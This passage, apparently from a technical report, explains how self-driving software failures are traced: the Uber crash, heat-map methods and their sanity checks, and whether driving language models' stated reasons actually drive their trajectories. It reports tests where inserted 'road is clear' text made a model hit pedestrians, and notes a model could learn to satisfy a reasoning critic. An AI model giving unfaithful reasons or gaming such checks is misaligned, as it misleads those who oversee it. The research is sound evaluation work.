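A driver can take over from such a system with a pedal or the steering wheel, and the car can record the position of each with a timestamp. If the accelerator pedal goes from 0% to 100% two seconds before a crash while the software is requesting 20%, investigators can tell where the command came from without interpreting a neural network. The record doesn't show what the driver was thinking or what the software would have done without the driver. To work out what the software would have done, engineers would have to run it again on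 the recorded sensor data.

### The Uber crash of 2018

The best-documented failure is an older one, the Uber test car crash that killed Elaine Herzberg on the night of 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In its 2019 report, the NTSB reconstructed second by second what the software had done.

The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its sensors detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact. She was roughly 110 metres away, and hard braking would have stopped the car in about 30 metres. But the software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle and back, and never identified her as a pedestrian. Engineers had written a rule that made the software stop using an object's earlier positions to predict its path whenever the object's classification changed.

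A person walking at 1.4 metres per second crosses a 3.5-metre-wide lane in 2.5 seconds. Two earlier positions are enough to reveal that movement. With only the current position, the software could treat the pedestrian as standing still in the next lane and therefore not in danger of being hit. Its design also did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

The software detected the imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. A rule then delayed braking for a second because Uber wanted to avoid hard stops for false alarms. The human operator was supposed to step in but had been looking at a phone. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

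Investigators could describe both rules exactly, and Uber's engineers could change them. The report contains no comparable explanation of why the classifications kept changing. Uber later ran its revised software on the recorded sensor data and told the NTSB that the software would have started braking about four seconds before the impact. This is good evidence that the new version could handle that crossing, but weaker evidence that it could handle a person with a shopping trolley, whose changing classifications might cause a different problem.

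### Which causes people could trace

People traced causes that could be identified outside the neural networks, such as the priority given to moving out of a bus's way, the discarded tracking history in Tempe and the remote agent's "No". Nobody has publicly explained what happened inside the learned components, including why Waymo's new prediction method gave a different answer about a loading bus, or why the software failed to recognise a construction zone, if it did. The companies may know more than they have published, since they have the internal data that NHTSA requests.

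Parts of the software that people can read contributed to several of these failures. On its own, Uber's one-second delay was a reasonable response to false alarms, and moving out of a bus's way is usually courteous. Both behaviors became dangerous when another component produced an output that their designers apparently hadn't allowed for. Replacing the networks with written rules wouldn't prevent such combinations, but it would make them easier to find and correct.

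Waymo's features for priority vehicles were in its software before August 2025, but they started sending cars past school buses only after the company changed the prediction method. Developers therefore can't test only the part they changed. After retraining a predictor, they also need to retest each rule that depends on its output, in the situations where a wrong output would do the most harm.

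## Explaining a trained network by its inputs

Public accounts of recent failures mostly identify a network's wrong output but don't explain what caused it. Researchers can look for the cause without retraining the network. Most of their methods change the input and measure how the output responds, or calculate how it would respond.

Kuznietsov and colleagues sort the research they reviewed into five uses of explanation:

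| Use | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable design | A traffic sign classifier that applies logical rules to colour and shape | Experts have to define the features |
| Surrogate model | A simpler model that imitates an object detector and estimates what affects its scores | It gives no formal guarantee of safety |
| Monitoring | A decision tree that rates the safety of each proposed action | It may be too simple to recognise a dangerous one |
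| Auxiliary explanation | A heat map of the image regions that influenced an output | It can look right and be wrong |
| Safety validation | Logical formulas that generate likely failures for testing | It is too slow to run while driving |

Most of the research on end-to-end driving falls under auxiliary explanations, and only five of the 84 publications concern validation. Heat maps appear under several headings and can be made in different ways.

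### How far the output moves when a pixel changes

Gradient saliency gives each pixel a number for how strongly a tiny change in it would affect the output:

saliency of pixel i = ∂S/∂xᵢ

Here S is a score from the network, such as one for braking, and xᵢ is the pixel's brightness. A saliency of 0.02 means raising the brightness by one unit would raise the score by about 0.02. Training uses the same calculus to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed. The software then colours the pixels with the highest saliency.

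The result holds only for very small changes. The single unit that computed max(0, 20 − gap) has a slope of −1 when the gap is 15 metres. At 25 metres its output and slope are both 0, so a saliency map would make the gap look irrelevant, even though it is the only reason the car isn't braking.

Integrated gradients deals with this by adding up the slopes between a baseline input and the real one. With a baseline of 0 metres, the output falls from 20 to 0 as the gap grows to 25 metres, and the method attributes the full −20 to the gap. With a baseline of 30 metres, it attributes nothing to the gap, because the output is 0 everywhere between 30 and 25 metres. The explanation therefore depends on which baseline someone chooses.

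### Covering part of the image

Occlusion tests larger changes. The software covers one region of the image, for instance with a grey patch, and runs the network again. Suppose the image at the van shows the pedestrian, the brake lights of a car ahead and a shop front. Two networks each give a braking score between 0 and 1:

| Region covered | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 |
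| Pedestrian | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Brake lights | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Shop front | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Pedestrian and brake lights | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Network A's score drops by 0.60 without the brake lights and by only 0.10 without the pedestrian, so a screen message such as "stopping for pedestrian" would be plausible but not faithful.

Network B brakes for either the pedestrian or the lights. When both are in the image, it still brakes if only one region is covered, so a heat map made by covering one region at a time is blank even though both regions matter. Covering regions in combination reveals that both matter, but 50 regions have more than 10¹⁵ combinations, so software can try only a small selection.

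The patch can also mislead, because the network's training images may not have included a grey rectangle in the road, and it might classify the rectangle as the back of a lorry. Counterfactual methods avoid this by generating a realistic image with a small difference that changes the decision. Kuznietsov and colleagues describe a system by Zemni and others in which a generative network slightly alters individual objects. If the car stops when the pedestrian faces the road and drives on when she faces away, the direction she faces probably matters. A grey patch couldn't show this. But the generator is also a learned component, and it may have changed her shadow when it turned her round. The driving network may have responded to the shadow.

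### Two steering networks from 2017

In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) examined PilotNet, an NVIDIA network that learned to steer from camera images by copying human drivers. They averaged the feature maps in each convolutional layer and multiplied the averages together, from the last layer back to the first. A pixel stood out only if its part of the image produced high values in every layer.

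The method highlighted lane lines and the bases of cars but ignored a nearly horizontal crosswalk line. On a street without lane markings, it highlighted the parked cars, and in another image it highlighted the grass at the edge of the road. A human driver would use the same cues, but that alone doesn't show that PilotNet used them.

To check, Bojarski and colleagues shifted the highlighted regions sideways, along with a 30-pixel margin around them, and left the rest of the image in place. Across 200 images, the median change in steering was nearly as large as when they shifted the whole image. Shifting only the background had much less effect. This is good evidence that PilotNet usually steered by the highlighted regions and their surroundings, but the median would barely change if it steered by something else in a few images.

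In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) built attention into a steering network. The network steered about as accurately as a similar one without attention. It divided each image into 200 cells and gave each cell an attention weight. Mapping these weights takes almost no extra computation because the network already calculates them.

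However, a high weight shows only that a cell's features reached the next part of the network, not that they affected the steering. The network might give a bush a high weight because road signs often stand in such places, but the bush does not affect the steering if the later layers detect no sign there.

Kim and Canny therefore grouped the high-weight areas into blobs, blacked out each blob in the image and measured the effect on the prediction. On two sets of recordings, 62% and 58% of the blobs were spurious, meaning that blacking out each one had no real effect. Some of those blobs may still have mattered in combination, like the pedestrian and the brake lights for network B. For example, if either of two lane lines is enough to steer by, hiding one changes little.

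### Testing the maps

Researchers also use covering to score heat maps from other methods. In a deletion test, the software covers the regions in the order the map ranks them, starting with the most important. If the map is faithful, the score should fall quickly. For network A, one map might rank the brake lights first and another the pedestrian:

| Regions covered | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Area under curve |
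|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lights, pedestrian, shop front | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Pedestrian, lights, shop front | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.47 |

The first map has the lower area, so it is correctly ranked as the better one. An insertion test starts with everything covered and reveals the regions in the same order, so a higher area is better. The first map gets 0.73 and the second 0.57. Both tests share occlusion's weakness, since they score the map by the network's response to unnatural images.

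In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so a map that explains the trained network should change substantially.

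Maps from plain gradients changed when layers were randomized, as did maps from Grad-CAM, a popular method that uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients to give a sharper picture, produced almost the same map no matter how many layers were randomized. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM, also failed the test.

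The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a classical method that outlines whatever is in an image without using a trained network. An outline of a pedestrian can seem to explain convincingly why a car braked, but an edge detector would draw the same outline if the car had not braked.

After several of the network's layers had become random, the integrated gradients map for a photograph of a bird still showed the bird's shape, but it no longer agreed with the original map about which pixels counted for or against the answer. The method multiplies each slope by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the picture remains visible in the map even when the slopes are noise. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that judging maps by eye is unreliable.

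Another test used networks trained on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training examples but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the answer, even though the network had learned nothing general about digits.

Later work has refined these tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. Guided backpropagation passed a modified test that used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods that leave the gradients unmodified responded to random weights, but the outcome depended partly on how the researchers randomised the weights. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable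 AI* (2024), a technical review, notes that a method can do well on other measures and still fail these tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to networks that find objects, a task closer to driving.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed a lot when the model's weights were randomized, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a map that doesn't respond to the weights can't explain what the network learned, but one that does respond can still highlight the wrong region.

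### Whether heat maps can warn of bad plans

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, tested whether the overall pattern of a heat map can show that a planned trajectory is likely to be bad. They ran three public end-to-end planners, BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD, on 150 recorded scenes from nuScenes. Each planner turns images from six cameras into a trajectory.

The software divides the six images into small regions and searches for the ones that matter most. Keeping only those regions should reproduce the original trajectory, and removing them should change it. The first condition helps with cases like network B, which still brakes hard when only the pedestrian is visible. To save time, the search ranks groups of neighbouring regions before ranking the regions within each group.

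Yang and colleagues then reduced each map to three numbers. The first measures how widely the influence is spread over all the images, and the second how widely it is spread within each camera's view. The third measures how unequally the cameras share it, from 0 if they contribute equally to 0.83 if one camera has all the influence. The researchers expected plans that rest on a small part of the view to be riskier, because something could easily hide that part.

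They compared these numbers with two signs of a bad plan: its average distance from the human driver's path, and whether it would have hit a labelled object in the recording.

| | BridgeAD | UniAD | GenAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision score, heat map patterns | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| The same, on scenes not used for fitting | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Collision score, number and layout of objects | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
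| Correlation of patterns with path error | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Computing time per sample | 4.5 min | 21 min | 2.9 min |

A collision score of 0.77 means that, given one plan that collides and one that doesn't, a risk estimate based on the patterns is higher for the colliding plan 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The patterns contain information that a simple count of nearby objects doesn't, and that information carries over to new scenes. When Yang and colleagues made the maps with RISE, a method that covers random parts of the images, the scores fell to between 0.64 and 0.73 but stayed above chance.

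The most informative pattern was overall spread for BridgeAD and UniAD, and spread within each camera's view for GenAD. Engineers would therefore have to fit the warning to each planner separately, and perhaps again after retraining.

The car's speed alone had a correlation of 0.40 with UniAD's path error, higher than that of the heat map patterns. A faster car covers more ground, so its errors in metres tend to be larger. Adding the patterns to speed and nine other facts about the scene raised the correlation from 0.41 to 0.48, so the patterns did provide some information beyond those facts.

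The method takes several minutes per sample, which is too slow for an alarm in a moving car, but it could help engineers decide which recordings to inspect. On new scenes, the 10% of plans with the highest predicted risk included 40% to 42% of the 10% with the largest path errors, about four times as many as a random selection would. About six in ten of the flagged plans were not among those with the largest errors. A plan can also depend on a small region for a good reason, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van.

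Yang and colleagues warn against treating the score as a safety certificate, because it describes a tendency across many plans and guarantees nothing about any single plan. The collisions were also hypothetical, because the planners never drove the car.

### Tracing and switching off internal features

A heat map over the input doesn't show what information the network extracted from the highlighted region. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) studied two end-to-end models, GTRS and iPad, that score many candidate trajectories and choose the best. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the embedding each model produces for each candidate just before scoring it.

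A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites an embedding as a list in which most entries are zero, then rebuilds the embedding from that list. The version chosen for GTRS had 256 entries, of which at most 64 could be active at once. Each entry, called a neuron, is meant to stand for one recognisable thing. Neurons were labelled by looking at the scenes that activated them most. Several responded to a car ahead, and another to yellow road markings at left turns.

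GTRS scores each candidate separately for collisions, traffic lights, progress and other aspects of driving. Motzkus and Bernhard replaced a neuron's value with its average and measured how much each score changed. The "car ahead" neurons affected all the scores, including the one for obeying traffic lights. GTRS had apparently learned to treat a car close ahead as a sign of a traffic light because cars often queue at lights, a case of causal confusion. For candidates likely to hit the car ahead, the same neurons had a much stronger effect on the collision scores, as they should.

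A simpler test showed that iPad did not use its rear camera. Removing the camera's images left the neurons unchanged, and the gradient from the model's output to those images was too small to measure. An assessor who saw a rear camera on the list of inputs might wrongly assume that the model used it to detect traffic behind the car.

Motzkus and Bernhard also used heat maps to trace individual neurons back to the camera images, and they explain why these maps can be misleading. A neuron may represent the lighting or layout of the whole scene, which has no single location to highlight, or it may depend on the car's speed instead of the image. In GTRS, the way the convolutions overlap can also make the centre of the image light up regardless of what the neuron represents.

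Finally, they switched off three neurons in GTRS without retraining it. They chose one because it lowered several scores, and the other two because they were closely related to it and also had a strong influence. The results below come from NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded driving, where 1 is the best score:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
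| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

Adding the autoencoder had lowered the overall score from 0.524, so the net gain was about 0.07. Changing the neurons changed the driving, which is stronger evidence than a heat map provides. But the three neurons were chosen for their effects on the scores, so the improvement doesn't show that anyone understood what they represented. The altered model also made less progress. On a real road, a driver behind might not expect the car to be so cautious, and NAVSIM's recorded traffic can't test that.

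### What an assessor can conclude from a heat map

A heat map that passes these tests can show which parts of the input the network relied on for one output, which is enough to find some faults. If the map for network A highlights the brake lights, engineers can add recordings in which a pedestrian crosses with no car ahead, retrain the network and cover the same regions again. Kuznietsov and colleagues describe a similar use by Nowak and others, who found false detections in a network that locates bus chargers and used the heat maps to improve its training data.

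The heat map doesn't show what the network inferred from that evidence. In the McAfee test, a good map would have highlighted the altered 3 on the speed limit sign whether the network read it as a 3 or an 8. In the van example, a map could highlight the pedestrian whether the network predicts she will stop or walk on.

Heat maps also work badly when the output depends on something being absent. GTRS gives its highest traffic light score when the scene has no traffic light, so the map has nothing to highlight. If a planner keeps its speed because it detected no pedestrian, the map may highlight a clear stretch of road without showing that the planner missed someone beside it.

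A map for one scene does not predict what the car will do in another, but it can help assessors choose what to test. If a map shows that the self-driving car relied on the brake lights of the car ahead, an assessor can remove that car in closed-loop simulation and see whether the self-driving car still stops for a pedestrian.

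## Planners that report concepts or reasons

Some planners output a reason for their driving in words, either as a concept from a fixed list, such as "close to cyclist", or as a sentence. This is easier to read than a heat map, which leaves the reader to guess what the planner inferred from the highlighted pixels. But the stated reason explains the car's behaviour only if the planner computes its trajectory from that reason, so that a different reason can lead to a different trajectory. If the planner computes the two separately, the reason can be wrong or missing without changing how the car drives.

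### Reasons computed beside the trajectory

Tesla says its network can output not only objects but also occupancy (which parts of the surrounding space are filled) and reasons in words. These are side outputs, since the driving commands don't pass through them. They may therefore not be the reasons for the steering and braking commands, even though the network computes both from much the same internal numbers.

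Suppose an embedding contains just two numbers. The first is high when there is a pedestrian ahead, and the second is high when the car in front has its brake lights on. In one scene the embedding is (3, 2), and the network computes

pedestrian output = 1 × 3 + 0 × 2 = 3

braking output = 0 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 2

Both outputs are correct, since there is a pedestrian and the car should brake. But the braking output gives the pedestrian's number a weight of zero. On a street with a pedestrian but no car in front, the embedding is (3, 0), so the side output still reports the pedestrian and the car doesn't brake.

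Researchers can also add a side output to a finished network. They freeze its weights and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a concept from the embedding. A probe that finds pedestrians 95% of the time shows that the embedding contains the information, but not that the planner uses it. To test that, researchers remove the information and run the rest of the network again. For an embedding h and a probe with weights w, one way is to subtract the part of h that lies along w:

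h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

With h = (3, 2) and w = (1, 0), the subtraction leaves (0, 2). The pedestrian output falls to 0 and the braking output stays at 2, so the pedestrian played no part in the braking. If the braking weights had been 0.5 and 0.5, the braking output would have fallen from 2.5 to 1. In a real embedding with hundreds of numbers, a second copy of the pedestrian information may remain after the subtraction, so an unchanged trajectory is weaker evidence than a changed one.

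Answers in English can also be side outputs. Alpamayo 2 Super, an open driving model with 34 billion weights, can answer questions such as why the car should slow down, and NVIDIA recommends this for finding out why a driving model behaved as it did. In the company's example code, the model answers in a separate run, in which it receives the driving data and the question but not the trajectory it planned. On 8,000 test questions, its answers had a similarity of 0.652 to the reference answers, compared with 0.450 for a general-purpose model. This result is evidence that the model describes scenes well, but it does not show what determined the trajectory.

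The same model can write reasons for manoeuvres in recorded drives, which developers then use to train other models. By default, it receives the path the car went on to take, so it is explaining a manoeuvre that already happened. On a busy street, there is nearly always some object that could explain it. *Alpamayo-R1*, NVIDIA's own 2025 paper on an earlier model, had criticised training data whose reasons refer to events the driver could not yet have seen.

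### How the Concept-Wrapper Network decides

Motional, a robotaxi company, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), a planner whose decisions have to pass through its stated concepts. Nature published the work in September 2026. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024), an earlier preprint, describes the design.

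A scene encoder turns the surroundings into an embedding, and the planner generates candidate trajectories. In the original planner, a network trained on human driving with inverse reinforcement learning then computed a reward for each candidate. CW-Net inserts a concept classifier before the reward computation. The classifier estimates how strongly each concept on its list applies, and the software computes the reward only from those estimates. The car follows the candidate with the highest reward.

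Suppose there are two concepts and the reward is

reward = −4 × (approaching stopped vehicle) − 1 × (standing still)

| Candidate | Approaching stopped vehicle | Standing still | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0.8 | 0 | −3.2 |
| Stop | 0.1 | 1 | −1.4 |

The car stops because the classifier gave the option of driving on a value of 0.8 for the first concept. Nothing else about the scene can affect the reward. If the value had been 0.2, the reward for driving on would have been −0.8 and the car would have driven on. In MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, Kenny calls CW-Net "causally faithful" in this sense.

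### A stopped vehicle that wasn't there

The team tested CW-Net in a Motional car on a private track, with a safety driver aboard. In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the reason. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped. CW-Net's display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle (Tomov, 2026, *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*).

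The explanation was faithful because it identified the number that made the planner stop, but that number was wrong about the road. An engineer can still use the explanation to rule out over-caution about cones as the cause. A passenger who read the same display would have been misinformed about the street.

CW-Net doesn't show what triggered the concept, because its classifier computes "approaching stopped vehicle" from an embedding that nobody can read. The trigger could have been a shadow, a kerb or a place that resembled somewhere cars had stopped in the training data. Removing the cone ruled out one candidate. To find the trigger, engineers would have to keep removing objects, or cover parts of the classifier's input as they would with any other opaque network.

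The classifier is also often wrong. The preprint gives a recall of 77% and a precision of 23%. If a concept applies at 100 moments, the classifier reports it at 77 of them but also makes about 258 false reports. High precision is always hard to achieve for rare events. If those 100 moments came from a drive of 10,000, the classifier would have raised a false report at under 3% of the other moments, but most of the reports on the display would still be wrong. MIT News gives a different size for the training set, 130 million labelled scenes, so these figures may have changed since the preprint.

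Low precision also casts doubt on the concept names. If there is usually no stopped vehicle when a number labelled "approaching stopped vehicle" is high, the number may be measuring something broader, such as a place where cars tend to stop. Kenny and colleagues trained CW-Net to reproduce the original planner's choices as well as to predict the concepts, so its concept values could carry any information that helps with the imitation. Concept-model researchers call this leakage. The decision would still pass through the number, but the displayed label would poorly describe what the number measures.

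### The cyclist the planner left out

In another test, the car stopped each time it approached a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed that it was stopping for the cyclist. CW-Net's concepts showed that the planner wasn't basing its decisions on the cyclist. The planner had chosen a trajectory that would have hit the cyclist, and the car stopped only because a separate emergency braking system intervened at close range. Tomov reports that the safety driver became more careful around the cyclist after noticing this.

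Here the display was informative because a concept was missing from it. In CW-Net, a concept with a value near zero can't have contributed much to the reward, whatever is on the road. If a cyclist were missing from a side output, the meaning would be ambiguous, because the planner might have been taking into account a cyclist that the side output had missed.

The test also shows that a faithful explanation of the planner's choice may not explain what the car did. CW-Net explained that choice, but it wasn't what stopped the car. Explaining the car's behaviour also requires a record of which component was in control. This is easy to keep because an emergency braking system can log when it takes over.

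The preprint's third track test, which involved parked vehicles, used a variant of CW-Net in which the concept classifier ran alongside the original planner, as a side output. The test can show how a driver responds to the concepts, but it is not evidence that the planner based any decision on them.

### What the concepts cost and whether they help people

Kenny and colleagues report that CW-Net's driving scores stayed within 1% of the original planner's, although forcing every decision through a short list of concepts could easily have made it worse. Since they trained CW-Net to copy the original, comparing the two is a good test of whether the concepts left out anything the original needed. The result is weaker evidence about today's best planners. Tomov describes the original as an earlier experimental version with "notable gaps", and a planner that bases its choices on finer details might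 lose more.

The preprint also reports an online study with 120 participants, based on situations from real drives in Las Vegas. People who saw CW-Net's explanations agreed less with a wrong belief about why the car behaved as it did. Their average rating was 3.37, against 5.46 for people who didn't see them. They also predicted the car's behaviour better. The difference in ratings is large, but it reflects what people believed after seeing an explanation. A side output that happened to be right could have produced the same difference, so evidence that the explanations are faithful has to come from CW-Net's design.

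### Writing the reason before the trajectory

Driving models built on language models can give reasons that nobody put on a list. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) is an open example. It converts camera video and the car's recent motion into tokens and writes a sentence that links a driving decision to something in the scene, such as slowing down because of a red light. A second network then generates a trajectory of 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds. Each item in this sequence can depend on everything before it:

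images → recent motion → reason → trajectory

The reason comes before the trajectory, so it can influence the trajectory. But the second network also receives the image features directly. In the van example, it could get the pedestrian's position from the images without using a sentence about her. CW-Net has no such second route, so its faithfulness follows from its design, while Alpamayo's has to be tested by experiment.

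NVIDIA trained a driving model to give reasons that match its planned trajectory. The company first trained the model on reasons that included a specific decision and a visible cause, leaving out vague ones such as "sunny weather". It then used reinforcement learning to reward matches between the trajectory and the text, and reports that this improved consistency by 37%.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a reward that scores each link in the chain from image to trajectory. A second network, the critic, gives each link a score between 0 and 1, and the reward adds the logarithms of the scores, which is equivalent to multiplying the scores. Three links at 0.9 multiply to 0.73. If one of them drops to 0.1, the product is 0.08, so two good links can't make up for a broken one. But the critic judges whether the links look sound, and a model could in principle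 learn to write text that satisfies it.

### Whether the words match the path

*Drive the Thoughts* compared the text and trajectories in 150 outputs from Alpamayo 1.5, a later version, in scenes reconstructed from real drives. People first judged the text without seeing the trajectory. They rejected a third of the sentences, mostly for describing something that wasn't there, such as a vehicle ahead that was actually in the next lane. They found 61 of 75 sentences acceptable for lane keeping, but only 16 of 42 for lane changes.

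Of the 100 acceptable sentences, 26 came with a trajectory that didn't match the sentence. Seven of those 26 trajectories were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning sign, but only about a quarter of the mismatched trajectories were unsafe. The researchers chose the scenes for variety, so these rates don't apply to ordinary driving.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) report a worse result in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They took every output in which the text announced a move to the left or right and checked which side the trajectory ended on. Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory matched its text in 71 of 155 cases, slightly below chance, while that of AutoVLA, another open model, matched in 187 of 202.

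Part of this may come from how they measured direction. They seem to have used the side on which the trajectory ended, without correcting for bends in the road. Many of Alpamayo's sentences describe a small nudge within the lane. On a right-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres, following the road moves a car 3.6 metres to the right over 60 metres, so a car that nudged half a metre left would still end up on the right. *Drive the Thoughts* found that automated judges detected mismatches better when they were given the trajectory's position relative to the lane. So 46% is probably too low, but even the 74% from human judges is low for text that is supposed to explain the trajectory.

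### What happens when someone edits the reason

Text and trajectory can also agree without either affecting the other, because a model can get both from the same red light. To test for an effect, researchers keep the images fixed, replace the text the model wrote and run the rest of the model again. Manalu and colleagues rewrote the decision, for instance from nudging left to nudging right, and measured how far the trajectory moved. Any new wording can shift the trajectory a little, so they subtracted the shift caused by a paraphrase with the same meaning:

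effect = shift after the edit − shift after a paraphrase

The table gives average effects in metres for the four models tested. The last column shows how far blanking the camera images moved the trajectory.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
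| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA's trajectory nearly always matched the decision stated in its text, but rewriting that decision changed the trajectory much less than deleting the text did. The most likely explanation is that the images determine both the text and the trajectory, and that the trajectory network needs some text in the usual place but doesn't depend much on its meaning. An assessor who checked only whether the text and trajectory agreed would have rated AutoVLA's explanations the best of the group.

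Alpamayo 1.5 shows the reverse pattern. Deleting its text changed almost nothing, but changing its meaning moved the trajectory by about half a metre or more. The model seems able to plan a path from the images alone, though a wrong sentence can change that path. The largest effect from altering the text was still only a fifth of that from blanking the cameras.

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast in a driving simulator. ORION's text agreed well with its speed. Inserting a passage that ORION had once written before braking cut the distance it planned to cover in three seconds by 0.44 metres on average. Shuffling the passage's words into nonsense had almost the same effect, 0.43 metres, and replacing the passage with the word "depicts" repeated over and over cut the distance by 0.85 metres. ORION's text does affect its driving, but through patterns unrelated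 to what the words mean, so the text can't be taken as an explanation of its driving.

Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of inserted text. On an empty road, text about a car ahead made it slow down, and after 5.9 seconds it had travelled 20 metres less than without the text. An instruction to speed up lengthened its planned path slightly. Nguyen and colleagues then put obstacles on the simulated road and inserted text describing the road as clear. Without that text, the car always stopped.

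| Obstacle | Crashes with "road is clear" inserted |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the kerb | 4 of 4 |
| Pedestrian in the middle of the lane | 3 of 4 |
| Stopped car filling the lane | 0 |

The text overrode the images when the obstacle was small but not when it was large. A pedestrian half hidden by a van counts as a small obstacle. If Alpamayo 1.5 failed to detect her and generated text saying the road was clear, that text could make it less likely to brake as she came into view. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a close link between text and action makes the text a better explanation but also lets errors in the text affect braking. These effect sizes are probably upper limits, because NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real video and the simulator's images may have been hard for it to interpret.

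Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) report a result in *CausalDriveBench* that seems to contradict this. When they replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning with text that called for conflicting manoeuvres, its trajectory didn't change, whichever of the model's inputs they masked. They tested only one scene, though, so the result doesn't show how often the text has no effect. Their main result comes from 13 models, most of them built for driving. The models that best answered questions about cause and effect were no better at predicting the path a human driver took. The correlation between accuracy on the questions and error in the trajectory was only −0.1.

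The results for the text were more encouraging when Manalu and colleagues edited the images. They used software to erase the object that a model had named as its reason, along with the object's shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. The new text no longer mentioned the object. In some cases, though, the text switched to a different manoeuvre while Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory stayed about the same.

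Reinforcement learning appears to strengthen the link between the reasoning text and the planned driving. The public version of Alpamayo-R1 lacks the reinforcement learning that version 1.5 received, and inserted text affected its planned speed three to five times less than it affected version 1.5's. But *Drive the Thoughts* cites a human evaluation by Foutter and others in which reinforcement learning often improved Alpamayo's trajectories while its reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

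### Does a readable planner drive worse?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued against relying on explanations of this kind in a 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Her first argument is that an explanation added to a black box must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the model, nobody would need the model. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and the person reading it can't tell which cases those are.

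The tests on driving models support her. She was mainly concerned with explanations that disagree with the model, but the tests also show a problem with explanations that agree with it. AutoVLA's text agreed with its trajectory 93% of the time and still had little influence on it, so even a high rate of agreement is poor evidence that an explanation gives the cause of the model's output.

Rudin also argues that people wrongly assume interpretable models are less accurate. When the inputs are meaningful quantities, many models usually fit the data about equally well, and at least one is likely to be simple enough to read. One of her examples is a short list of rules, based on age, sex and past offences, that predicts rearrest about as accurately as a secret commercial score used in US courts.

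The evidence largely supports Rudin's argument for readable models when a planner receives a list of objects with positions and speeds. In ordinary traffic, the readable planner PDM-Closed still scores within a few points of the best planner. Her argument is weaker for perception, where no short list of rules has come close to a trained network. For images, Rudin recommends networks that compare parts of a picture with examples from the training set. A person can look at the example, but the network measures similarity inside an embedding, so it may have matched the two for a reason the person doesn't see.

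CW-Net falls between the two. Its 1% difference in driving score is good evidence against a large trade-off between performance and interpretability in the final choice of trajectory. However, CW-Net doesn't meet Rudin's standard, because its scene encoder and concept classifier are as opaque as before.

Alpamayo-R1, which generates reasons as well as trajectories, planned up to 12% more accurately on difficult scenes than a version that produced only trajectories. The gain may not come from the reasons being true or from the car acting on them. Training a model to describe what matters in a scene can improve its embeddings, and that improvement would remain even if the trajectory network didn't use the generated reasons. Manalu and colleagues cite experiments by Song and others in which models planned well without generating any reasoning.

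*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these models, notes that long reasoning is too slow for real-time driving, which is one reason some designs produce the trajectory without waiting for the text. Alpamayo-R1 limits its reasons to about a sentence and takes 99 milliseconds to produce both the text and the trajectory, during which a car at 25 mph travels 1.1 metres. A sentence that short might mention only the pedestrian at the van or only the cyclist in the next lane, even if both affected the path.

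## What crash statistics can and cannot show

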